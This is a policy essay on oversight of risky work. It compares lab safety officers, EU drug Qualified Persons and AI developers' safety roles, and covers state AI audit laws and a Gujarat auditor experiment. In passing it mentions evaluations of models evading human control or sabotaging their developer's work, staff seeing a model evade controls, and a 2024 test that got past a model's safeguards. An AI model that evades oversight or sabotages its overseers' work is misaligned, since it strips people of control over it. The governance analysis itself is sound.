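On 7 January 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University was stirring an explosive compound in a mortar when the compound detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but has no enforcement powers, reconstructs the accident in *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*.

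The student and a first-year colleague were working on a federally funded project to detect explosives. They had been making 50 to 300 milligrams of the compound at a time. Their tests used up a lot of material and they worried that batches would differ, so they decided to make about 10 grams at once. That was about 100 times the 100-milligram limit set by the two professors in charge. The professors had set the limit only by word of mouth, and none of the students the Board interviewed understood it to be strict. No written policy required the students to ask first, and they didn't. They had noticed that small amounts did not explode on impact when wet, and assumed that a large amount would behave the same way.

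Texas Tech had a Chemical Hygiene Plan and someone acting as Chemical Hygiene Officer. It had adopted the plan voluntarily, because federal OSHA rules do not cover employees of Texas's public universities. A university inspector and the chemistry department's safety adviser both inspected the department's 118 laboratories. They frequently found violations and reported them to the professor concerned and the head of department, who often did nothing.

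The safety office could not close a laboratory and saw itself as a "consultant". It belonged to the facilities department and reported to the vice-president for administration and finance, while the professors answered to their head of department, the dean and the provost. Nobody expected the office to send its findings to the provost or the vice-president for research, who could have put pressure on the professors. Some professors felt the inspectors were "building a case" against them and said they could not "babysit" their students.

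The same research groups had two warnings about three years earlier. In one, a student's reaction began to give off nitrogen with loud bangs. Another student suggested taking it out of its ice bath, which made the banging worse, and she fled. The group concluded that she should have stayed to inform the emergency responders. In the other, a student mixed up the units and made 30 grams of an explosive. A professor learned of it at a group meeting and immediately divided the material into smaller quantities. The student who was later injured saw this happen, but nobody reported it outside the groups.

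The Board's evidence suggests that an officer with the power to close laboratories might not have prevented the explosion. Texas Tech had modelled its plan on the Laboratory Standard, so the plan required written procedures and prior approval only for health hazards. A separate university procedure for explosives covered training but not prior approval. An officer who enforced the plan perfectly would have found no rule in it against the 10-gram batch, and probably would not have known about the batch until it exploded.

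Weak enforcement was still part of the problem. Texas Tech's internal investigation found violations of more than 20 of the university's own protocols and procedures, according to *TTU’s Ongoing Response*. The university then hired more inspectors and moved the safety office under the vice-president for research, who controls internal research money. *TTU Self-Imposed Recommendations* also proposed making laboratory safety part of the annual evaluations of colleges, departments and faculty. This would be an inexpensive way to strengthen a safety officer's position, since professors would have a personal reason to act on the officer's reports.

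Texas Tech addressed the accident most directly by adding explosives to the research that a university committee had to review in advance. An outside board of experts recommended a limit of 500 milligrams for all the universities in the project, following a Navy guideline that this amount can injure someone but not permanently. The Texas Tech professors chose 50 milligrams for their laboratories and documented the decision.

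### An officer who must sign first

European medicines law gives a company's safety specialist far more power. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, every licensed drug manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person permanently at its disposal. The company cannot release a batch until this person has certified in a register that it meets the legal requirements. The company must keep the register available to inspectors for at least five years.

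The directive also normally requires a Qualified Person to have completed a university-level course of at least four years in a subject such as pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or biology, and to have two years of practical experience with a licensed manufacturer. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who faces proceedings for neglecting their duties. Unlike a Chemical Hygiene Officer, a Qualified Person can be an outside contractor, which small manufacturers find useful.

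The main difference from Texas Tech is that a batch stays in the warehouse unless a Qualified Person signs, whereas the Texas Tech laboratory kept running if the inspector did nothing. Even if the inspector had had the power to close the laboratory, using it would have meant confronting a professor, and most people find it easier to withhold a signature than to interrupt a colleague's work.

However, the Qualified Person has an advantage that an AI safety officer would lack. A regulator has already approved the medicine and its specification, so the Qualified Person mostly has to confirm that each batch matches it. Releasing a new AI model is closer to approving a new drug, because the officer would have to decide whether the model was safe enough in the first place, without an agreed standard. A veto is therefore much more useful if the law also sets some of the limits the officer must apply.

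### Who can say no at an AI company

Anthropic has the nearest equivalent to a single responsible officer. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, committed the company to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, and later versions kept the post. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024 from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish.

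Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, monitors whether the work has enough resources, and receives staff reports of possible violations. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and on any development or release that depends on it. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission. The board and the Trust must approve the risk report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks its competitors already create.

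A joint decision seems to give each of the two a veto, but the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. Its governance section does not specify who manages the officer or who can remove them. The officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation" and helps propose changes to the policy, so the same person can apply a rule, interpret it and suggest a looser one, although the board must approve any change.

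As a co-founder, Kaplan is harder to ignore or dismiss than a hired specialist, and as chief science officer he understands the models. But he also has a great deal to gain from the company's success, and he may have to judge work that he helped to direct.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, appointed by the chief executive, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee is the stronger check. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that this committee could require safety measures, up to halting a release.

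Google DeepMind relies on committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework left approval of safety plans to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as its AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Several people must agree to take a risk, but an outsider can't tell which of them would be accountable for a bad decision.

| Role | What it can block | Who has the last word |
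|---|---|---|
| Chemical Hygiene Officer | Nothing, unless the employer grants the power | The employer |
| EU Qualified Person | The release of any batch | The Qualified Person, subject to the regulator |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Development and release decisions, jointly with the chief executive | Both together; no procedure if they disagree |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Nothing; it recommends | The chief executive, unless the board or its safety committee intervenes |
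| Google DeepMind's councils | Safety plans that need their approval | One or more councils, depending on the case |

The law requires only the first two roles. The companies can change the others, although OpenAI would have to address any objections from Delaware.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is good evidence that a willing chief executive can stop a release, but little evidence of whether a safety officer could stop a release that the chief executive wanted.

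That case will matter more as Anthropic prepares to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The Trust may offer little protection. In Mowshowitz's reading (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and they and the employees together can overrule the Trust.

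### What the state laws require

Illinois comes closest to making such a post compulsory. From 2028, the outside auditor must report on how the company controls its own compliance, and this part of the report has to cover the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible. The word "empowerment" matters because an auditor can't assess it from the organisation chart alone. At Texas Tech, an auditor would easily have found a designated officer, but would have had to read old inspection reports to discover that nobody acted on them.

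However, the Illinois General Assembly did not expressly require developers to designate anyone. A framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices", and a company could describe practices that leave nobody in charge. The auditor would presumably criticise this, but the company probably would not have broken the law. A large developer must give the state the names of its major owners and three points of contact, but none of them has to be in charge of safety.

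The gap seems to come from borrowing only part of an older text. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had nearly the same wording for its audit, but it also required developers to designate senior personnel to carry out their safety protocols. New York's legislature passed a similar duty in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's enacted law, and the final text appears to keep only the general duty to describe internal governance. A drafter can close the gap with one sentence that requires the developer to appoint an officer and tell the regulator who it is.

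### Designing the post

The Chemical Safety Board advises that safety inspectors report directly to someone with the authority to make improvements. Texas Tech chose the vice-president for research, who has influence over professors but also a reason to want more research. An AI developer that put its safety officer under the head of research would face the same trade-off. Reporting to the chief executive would give the officer more authority, but the chief executive may be the person pushing hardest for a release.

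The best arrangement is probably for the officer to work for the chief executive day to day and also report to a board committee at least quarterly, without other executives present. The committee would then hear about a disagreement before the release. Under Anthropic's usual procedure, the board learns of the decision after the officer and the chief executive have made it.

A law could combine the Qualified Person's signature with a power to stop work. It could require the officer's signature for a short list of steps, such as wide internal use of a new model, public release, or switching off a safeguard. The officer could stop any other work for, say, seven days. Only the board could end the stop early, and it would have to send its written reasons to the regulator.

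Stopping work by mistake would be expensive. A halted training run leaves costly computers idle, and an over-cautious officer could lose the company customers. After the Texas Tech explosion, universities in the project voluntarily stopped their work with explosives, for about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten elsewhere. A time limit on the officer's order would reduce these losses. But the officer is more likely to stop work too rarely than too often, since they have to keep working with the same colleagues. Few steps should need the officer's signature, or the officer will start signing without reading.

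**Protection from dismissal.** A veto is of little use if the chief executive can replace the person who holds it. Under the EU's data protection law, many organisations that handle personal data must appoint a data protection officer. This officer reports to the highest level of management, and the organisation may not dismiss or penalise them for doing the job. An AI law could offer similar protection by allowing only the board to remove the safety officer and requiring it to send its reasons to the regulator within a few days. The board could still dismiss an incompetent officer.

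The company needs to take similar care with the officer's pay. Suppose an officer owns $20 million of the company's shares and expects a delayed release to lower their price by 5 per cent. Refusing to sign would cost the officer $1 million. The company could pay the officer in cash, or in shares that the officer can't sell for several years, by which time a bad decision may have become apparent.

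Personal liability, through the threat of a fine or a professional ban, would make an officer read the evidence carefully and give them a good answer to an impatient chief executive. But a company could appoint someone with little power and blame that person after an accident. Good candidates would foresee this and either refuse the job or accept it and object to everything.

The Chemical Safety Board warns against focusing on the people closest to an accident, because this can leave the organisation's own failings in place. But it also found that no single person at Texas Tech was accountable for keeping the plan current and enforcing it. So a law has to make someone answerable without excusing everyone else. It could punish the officer for knowingly signing a false statement, but not for an honest judgement that turned out to be wrong. The chief executive should have to sign too, as chief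 executives must for company accounts under US securities law, and should take on the liability if they go ahead against the officer's written advice. It can also be right to hold the leader of the work responsible, as prosecutors did when they charged the professor who ran a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, after a fatal fire there in 2008.

No one person is an expert in biological weapons, computer security and the behaviour of AI models, which is an argument for giving the job to a committee. The Laboratory Standard allows for both an officer and a committee. But each member of a committee can easily assume that someone else has checked. A developer could instead have one officer who signs, with specialist deputies in the teams that train and release models. A deputy should be able to sign when the officer is away, and the officer should record any disagreement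 from a deputy.

The law should also set requirements for who may hold the post. There is no standard degree in AI safety, so these would be hard to model on the qualifications required of a Qualified Person. Several years' experience of testing advanced models would be a reasonable minimum for now. The officer should not also run the work that needs approval, which might rule out a head of research.

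*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law provide for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. They would have some of an insider's knowledge without depending on the company as their employer. Anthropic has begun working with some. Embedded evaluators could tell the board or the regulator if the officer was being ignored, but the company would still need someone inside it who has to sign.

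### Protecting staff who speak up

Even a powerful officer learns about most problems from other people. At Texas Tech, a whole research group could have told the safety office about the 30 grams of explosive. Staff at AI developers may likewise see a model evade its controls, or a manager soften a test report, long before the officer does. They are also best placed to report an officer who has stopped doing the job.

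California's law prohibits retaliation against staff who report catastrophic risks, and requires that staff be told their rights and given an anonymous reporting channel, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In Illinois, a developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists. Large developers must also accept anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except anyone a report accuses.

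These protections have gaps that a drafter should not copy. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who merely uses an unreleased model every day may not qualify, and would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. A safety researcher fired in retaliation might also have to rely on it, because the new act does not list retaliation among the offences that carry a civil penalty and gives individuals no right to sue. The new act also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts reports that covered employees make "under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20.

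The safety officer would almost certainly count as a covered employee, which gives the officer some protection that the Laboratory Standard doesn't provide. But the act protects disclosure, and an officer who refuses to sign without explaining why has not disclosed anything. Putting the refusal and the reasons for it in writing would probably help. A statute could remove the doubt by treating a refusal to approve as a protected report.

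Anthropic goes further than Illinois in some respects. Any member of staff can report a possible breach of its policy, anonymously if they wish, and can choose between the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, one recipient must be a board member. At least 200 employees receive each risk report without redactions, so many people could notice a misleading public version. In March 2026, Anthropic also published a route for informal questions about possible violations, which may suit someone unsure whether anything is wrong.

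That kind of uncertainty is common with near misses. A student who finds 30 grams of explosive where there should be much less has not necessarily seen anyone break a rule, and an engineer who sees a model try a blocked command may think the safeguard worked as intended. Neither event would meet the Illinois test of a specific and substantial danger. The Chemical Safety Board recommended that Texas Tech set up a reporting system for near misses, with one person responsible for ensuring that someone acts on them. In an AI company the safety officer could do that job, and the law could protect any employee who reports a near miss in good faith, however minor.

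## Commissioning outside review

A safety officer and the staff who report problems to that officer depend on the company for their pay. An outside reviewer can check their work more freely, unless the company controls the reviewer in some other way. The rules on who chooses, pays and checks the reviewer therefore matter as much as the requirement to have one.

### What laboratories get

The Laboratory Standard leaves outside review to the employer. A laboratory can hire a consultant to help write its plan or inspect its rooms, and the consultant reports only to the laboratory. Small and medium-sized businesses can also ask for a free visit from OSHA's On-Site Consultation Program, which state agencies and universities run separately from OSHA's inspectors. These consultants point out hazards confidentially and don't issue fines. In return, the employer must agree to correct any serious hazard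 by a set date.

Many hospital laboratories seek accreditation from the College of American Pathologists, which sends staff from other laboratories to inspect them every two years. Insurers may also inspect a building before setting a premium. But a private research laboratory may never have either kind of inspection, and the outside experts advised Texas Tech only after the explosion.

Confidential advice encourages honesty, because a manager who faces no penalty has less reason to hide a problem. It works best for laboratories that already want to improve, since a careless manager can choose not to ask for it. The public also learns nothing from it, which is a more serious drawback for AI because most of the people at risk are outside the company.

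### The Illinois audit, step by step

From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer in Illinois must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the act. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date gets 90 days before the duty begins. Section 10 requires developers to write and follow a frontier AI framework, publish reports on new models, send summaries of internal risks to the state, and avoid misleading statements. The duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them directly.

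The act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so a report on models from early 2028 could appear after the developer has replaced them.

**Competence.** The Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm with a record of hiring such experts could qualify. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although frontier AI has no agreed standards yet. The state does not license auditors or approve the developer's choice.

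**Independence.** Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. This clearly bars an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but the act does not define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether an auditor may also sell the developer consulting or safety testing. The developer pays the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.

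**Access.** The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for documents at risk of espionage, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a disputed finding a year later. The clause refers only to "materials" and does not expressly entitle the auditor to interview staff or run tests on a model.

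The auditor's report must say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, explain any material deviations and, where relevant, recommend ways to improve compliance. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including the power of the senior staff responsible. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the act does not define "internal controls", so auditors will have to decide how far to look. The report must name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the method and the kinds of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it.

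Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

DLA Piper finds no provision explicitly entitling any state body to see the unredacted report. The legislature may have expected the state to obtain some full reports anyway, because it exempted unredacted copies held by the state from public records requests. A drafter should remove the doubt by requiring the auditor to send the full report directly to the regulator, so that the developer cannot hide an embarrassing finding from the state by calling it a trade secret.

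### How a weak plan could pass

The Illinois audit is a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer has done what the law and its own framework require. An adequacy review would assess whether the framework is good enough, assuming everyone follows it.

Suppose Company A promises in its framework to ask each new model, through an ordinary chat window, 20 questions about making biological weapons. The company may release the model if it refuses to answer at least half of them. The staff ask the questions, and the model refuses 11. If the framework also describes an approach to each of the other required topics and the company has followed it, the auditor can truthfully report full compliance without having to say whether 11 refusals are enough.

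Company B promises much more. Its framework requires biologists to make 500 attempts to get dangerous help from the model, using every technique they know, and forbids release if any attempt succeeds. The company releases the model after 480 failed attempts because the biologists have run out of time. If the auditor considers the missing 20 attempts material, it will report a deviation. Company B would then look worse than Company A, even though it tested its model far more thoroughly.

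Vague promises would pass this kind of audit too. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives the example of "we may also solicit external expert input". The Center wants developers to publish concrete commitments that an auditor can verify, but the audit gives developers another reason to avoid making them.

The distinction between compliance and adequacy also applies in a laboratory. In 1996 a compliance auditor at Dartmouth could have watched Karen Wetterhahn put on gloves and work in a fume hood, and found nothing wrong. An adequacy reviewer would have had to ask whether anyone had tested those gloves against dimethylmercury.

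The simplest fix would be to add the question to the auditor's report. The auditor would need minimum standards to give a firm verdict, and Illinois has not set any. But without them, the auditor could still describe the most serious ways the plan might fail even if everyone followed it. Company A would then have to publish the auditor's finding that its test checks very little.

### What happened when Gujarat changed its audits

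The most useful evidence on how to hire an auditor comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure the plant's air and water pollution. The written rules seemed strict. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports.

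Plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. Some auditors evidently recorded pollution readings they had never taken.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

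- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where or when.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

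Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For one pollutant, fine particles from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. The auditors had put 73 per cent of the plants just below the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, while the colleges found 19 per cent in that range.

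The auditors seem to have chosen numbers that were legal but not suspiciously good. Plants that controlled their pollution carefully might also cluster just below a limit, since going further costs money. But that can't be the main explanation for the auditors' numbers, because the colleges' readings show no such cluster.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reporting by about 80 per cent. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 per cent. The dirtiest plants improved most, presumably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

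In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firms reported more accurately at the plants covered by the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest people.

Duflo and colleagues tested all four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes support one another. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements, and a higher fee without re-checks would leave auditors free to take bribes. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, which would weaken the effect of the re-checks. The researchers also found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped on their own.

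Even under the new rules, auditors reported 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the colleges' measurements. The regulator also already had a record of acting on bad results, having cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. More honest audits might change much less where a regulator rarely punishes anyone.

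### Gujarat's rules and Illinois's rules

| Feature | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's new system | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a flat rate | The developer, at a negotiated price that can't depend on the results |
| Re-checks | None | 20 per cent of readings, unannounced | None required |
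| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year | None |
| Who certifies auditors | The regulator, every two years | The regulator, every two years | Nobody |
| Limit on repeat audits of one client | Three years in a row | New assignments set by lottery | None |

On most of these features, Illinois resembles the system that failed, and it lacks some safeguards the old system had. It goes further than the old practice by banning payment that depends on the audit's result, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. An auditor can therefore still expect a harsh report to lose them the client, even if it pays the same as a favorable one. There are only about five leading developers, so losing one client could mean losing a fifth of the market.

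The comparison is limited because Gujarat's auditors were small firms selling a cheap, routine service, while a frontier developer's auditor will work under its own name on a report that journalists and rivals will read. Its reputation for rigour may be worth more to it than any one contract. But well-known credit rating agencies also had reputations to protect, and Duflo and colleagues cite evidence of biased ratings among them.

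Illinois could easily copy some of Gujarat's changes. The emergency management agency already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the act. The legislature could add the cost of audits to that charge, and the agency could choose and pay the auditors. Because so few firms are qualified, the agency might have to assign them by judgement instead of by lottery, and let a developer object to an auditor with a documented conflict of interest.

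Re-checking an audit of an AI developer is harder because the auditor produces opinions as well as measurements. But much of a compliance audit is factual, and someone else can verify it. A second reviewer could repeat a test on a saved copy of the model, compare the date of a safety review with the release date, or confirm that the people who signed a form had read the results. The regulator could have another firm check a random fifth of the findings in each audit. This would work even with five audits a year, since each would contain many findings.

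Paying auditors for accuracy seems the least suitable part to copy. Two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a safety manager has enough authority, so an auditor whose fee depended on agreeing with a second reviewer would try to guess what that reviewer would say. A better approach would be to keep the fee fixed and stop assigning work to auditors who repeatedly miss plain facts.

### Outside audits of chemical plants

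Chemical plants in the United States must audit their compliance with EPA's accident rules at least every three years, and they can use their own staff. EPA has changed its position more than once on whether to require outside auditors. Its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) recounts how the agency added safety requirements in 2017, paused key parts before most of them took effect, rescinded or modified some in 2019, and restored many in 2024. The 2024 version required an outside audit after a plant had a reportable accident.

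In February 2026 EPA proposed either dropping the 2024 third-party audit requirements or applying them only to plants with two accidents in five years. Under both options, it would still impose outside audits through enforcement cases and settlements. The whole proposal drew about 31,000 comments, according to Spencer Fane. The existing requirements apply until EPA issues a final rule.

EPA estimates that the change to audits would save companies between $1.9 million and $7.5 million a year, at most about 3 per cent of the savings from the whole proposal, so cost does not seem to be the main issue. EPA's broader complaint is the lack of accident data, but the agency changed the rule so often that the outside audits had little time to produce any.

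Auditing plants that have already had an accident makes sense where small accidents are common and give warning of larger ones. It concentrates auditors' time on the plants with the worst records. Waiting for two catastrophes would be absurd for AI developers, but a legislature could keep the annual compliance audit for every developer and require an immediate adequacy review after a lesser event, such as a critical safety incident, a serious near miss or the theft of model weights.

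EPA's changes also show the risk of building a profession on one regulation. A firm that had trained auditors for the 2017 rule would have lost much of its expected business within two years. AI auditors could lose business in the same way if Congress overrides the state laws, and they may hesitate to invest until they know whether it will.

### Who reviews AI developers now

Several organisations already examine frontier models, mostly at the developers' invitation. METR has published some of the most detailed work. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave METR access to the model and its reasoning, along with background information about its training. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by any of the routes studied, such as speeding up AI research or evading human control. That conclusion relied partly on information from OpenAI that METR could not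 fully check, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication.

In October 2025 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on whether its Claude models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic had judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR agreed with that conclusion but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. The review was much closer to an adequacy review than anything Illinois requires, because METR assessed whether Anthropic's reasoning was sound.

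Governments have their own evaluators. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute have tested models under voluntary agreements. In a joint exercise in 2024, when both bodies had different names, the American team used publicly known methods to attack the built-in safeguards of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got past them in most cases. The two institutes published their results about a month after Anthropic released the model.

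The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, works on standards for such reviews. It has proposed four levels of assurance, from a short review with limited access to one that would be rigorous enough for rival governments to rely on.

Access determines how much a reviewer can learn. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains that an outsider who can only send questions to a model over the internet can find out whether it will encourage self-harm in response to a test question, but not how often real users ask such questions or which filters and training steps shaped the answer. The company may also change the model afterwards, or send different questions to different versions of it.

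These reviews show that outside reviewers can already do useful work, including finding faults. But the developer usually decides whether to invite a reviewer, when the work starts and how much the reviewer can see. A legal duty to commission a review every year would prevent a developer from skipping a year in which it expected bad news.

### Whether there are enough auditors

The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois bill. They argued that an audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. New York's legislature had earlier passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped from the final law after months of negotiation strongly influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for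 Business and Human Rights.

The Center replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create demand for auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, written when the bill passed, put the preparation time at about a year and a half. The Center also calls the audit "relatively modest", because the auditor only has to verify that a developer followed its own framework.

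The industry groups are right that qualified auditors are scarce. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) analyzes a federal policy blueprint that OpenAI published in June and writes that a pool of qualified auditors "does not meaningfully exist today". The blueprint calls for annual audits but also asks the government to certify assessors and help fund new ones, which would be unnecessary if there were already enough.

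However, a shortage of auditors is a better reason to delay an audit requirement than to reject one. Few people will train for a profession with no clients, so waiting for the profession to mature before requiring audits could mean waiting indefinitely. Accountants and security auditors already have some of the skills a compliance audit needs, such as tracing a decision through records and checking who approved it. They would need specialists for the technical parts, but not many, because there are only a few developers to audit.

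The Center's reply is weaker as a defence of the audit's value. The audit is feasible in 2028 largely because it leaves out adequacy, the hardest and most important question. A legislature could require a compliance audit in the first year and add an adequacy review two or three years later, on a date written into the statute so that auditors know what to prepare for. The Center suggests that the Illinois agency meanwhile issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate, which would at least discourage a developer from hiring an auditor to do the minimum.

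### Licensed private verifiers

Another way to get competent auditors is for the government to license them. Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", an idea she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to choose one of these regulators, pay it and follow its rules.

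For example, the government might require that a model give a terrorist no more help in developing a biological weapon than existing tools do. Each private regulator would design its own tests for this and apply them to its clients. A developer in good standing with its private regulator would also be in good standing with the government. A private regulator whose methods fell short would risk losing its licence and therefore all its clients.

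The closest existing model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for US stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve its rules. FINRA has no competitors, but Hadfield wants several licensed regulators to compete. The competition is meant to attract investment in better ways of testing AI, which governments struggle to develop.

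Competition could also reward leniency, as it did in Gujarat. Hadfield answers that a private regulator would lose all its clients if the government found that it had failed. But Gujarat's auditors could also lose their certificates, and the threat did little while nobody re-checked their work. A lenient regulator of catastrophic risk would be even harder to catch, because its clients might go years without a catastrophe however poor its tests were. The government would need to repeat some of the tests itself, which requires much of the expertise the proposal is supposed to get from the private sector.

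The small number of developers is another difficulty. Hadfield says a regulatory market needs enough scale in each field to support competition, and expects fewer private regulators than companies. With five leading developers, that might mean two or three regulators. A government could hardly close one if the others had no staff to take over its clients. Regulatory markets seem better suited to fields with thousands of companies, such as AI hiring tools.

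*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar but voluntary system. A developer could choose a private body, authorised and overseen by the government, to certify that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed when a customer misused its models could not sue the developer under tort law, which covers most claims for injury. This would give developers a strong reason to join. But it would also make a lenient certificate much more valuable to them, at the expense of victims who had no say in choosing the certifier. Ball includes safeguards to stop certifiers from competing to be lenient, but they would have to be very good to justify taking away victims' right to sue.

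Legislators are already considering licensing outside auditors. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have the federal government license and oversee "independent verification organizations", according to DLA Piper. Large frontier developers would hire these organisations to audit them. Virginia's SB 384 is more cautious, directing state officials to study whether such a system would be feasible and what effect it would have.

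Licensing auditors would fill a gap in the Illinois act, which has no way to remove a bad auditor. Developers could still shop for the most lenient licence holder, so the federal draft would be much stronger if the government also assigned the auditors.

A developer may satisfy the Illinois act by complying with a federal law that the state agency has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois and that cover the developer's risk assessments and its reporting of critical safety incidents. The Illinois act does not clearly require its own auditors to examine incident reporting directly.

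### Government assessors

Khan questions whether private auditors are needed. The US government relies on certified private assessors to check the security of cloud computing services because there are too many for it to assess alone. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could assess them directly. Khan thinks this might be quicker to set up than a new private industry and easier to keep independent, since the companies would not be paying the assessors.

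Government assessors would have another advantage in the areas that matter most for catastrophic risk, because judging whether a model gives real help with a nuclear or biological weapon can require classified information that the government already holds. A private firm would need security clearances and protected computers to use that information.

Ball argues that a centralised government regulator would adapt too slowly and would be a poor choice politically. Hadfield likewise points to public agencies' tight budgets and to officials who later take jobs in the industry they regulate. Khan accepts part of this criticism. CAISI would need people who have worked at frontier developers, so it would need rules to stop them from judging former employers or inspecting a company while negotiating a job there. The work could also outgrow a small staff as developers release more versions and use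 more models internally.

Government assessors may also face pressure from their superiors. An administration could discourage a damaging report because it wants American companies to stay ahead, or encourage one because it dislikes a particular company. Private auditors are less exposed to this pressure, although a firm that depends on government assignments could still face it.

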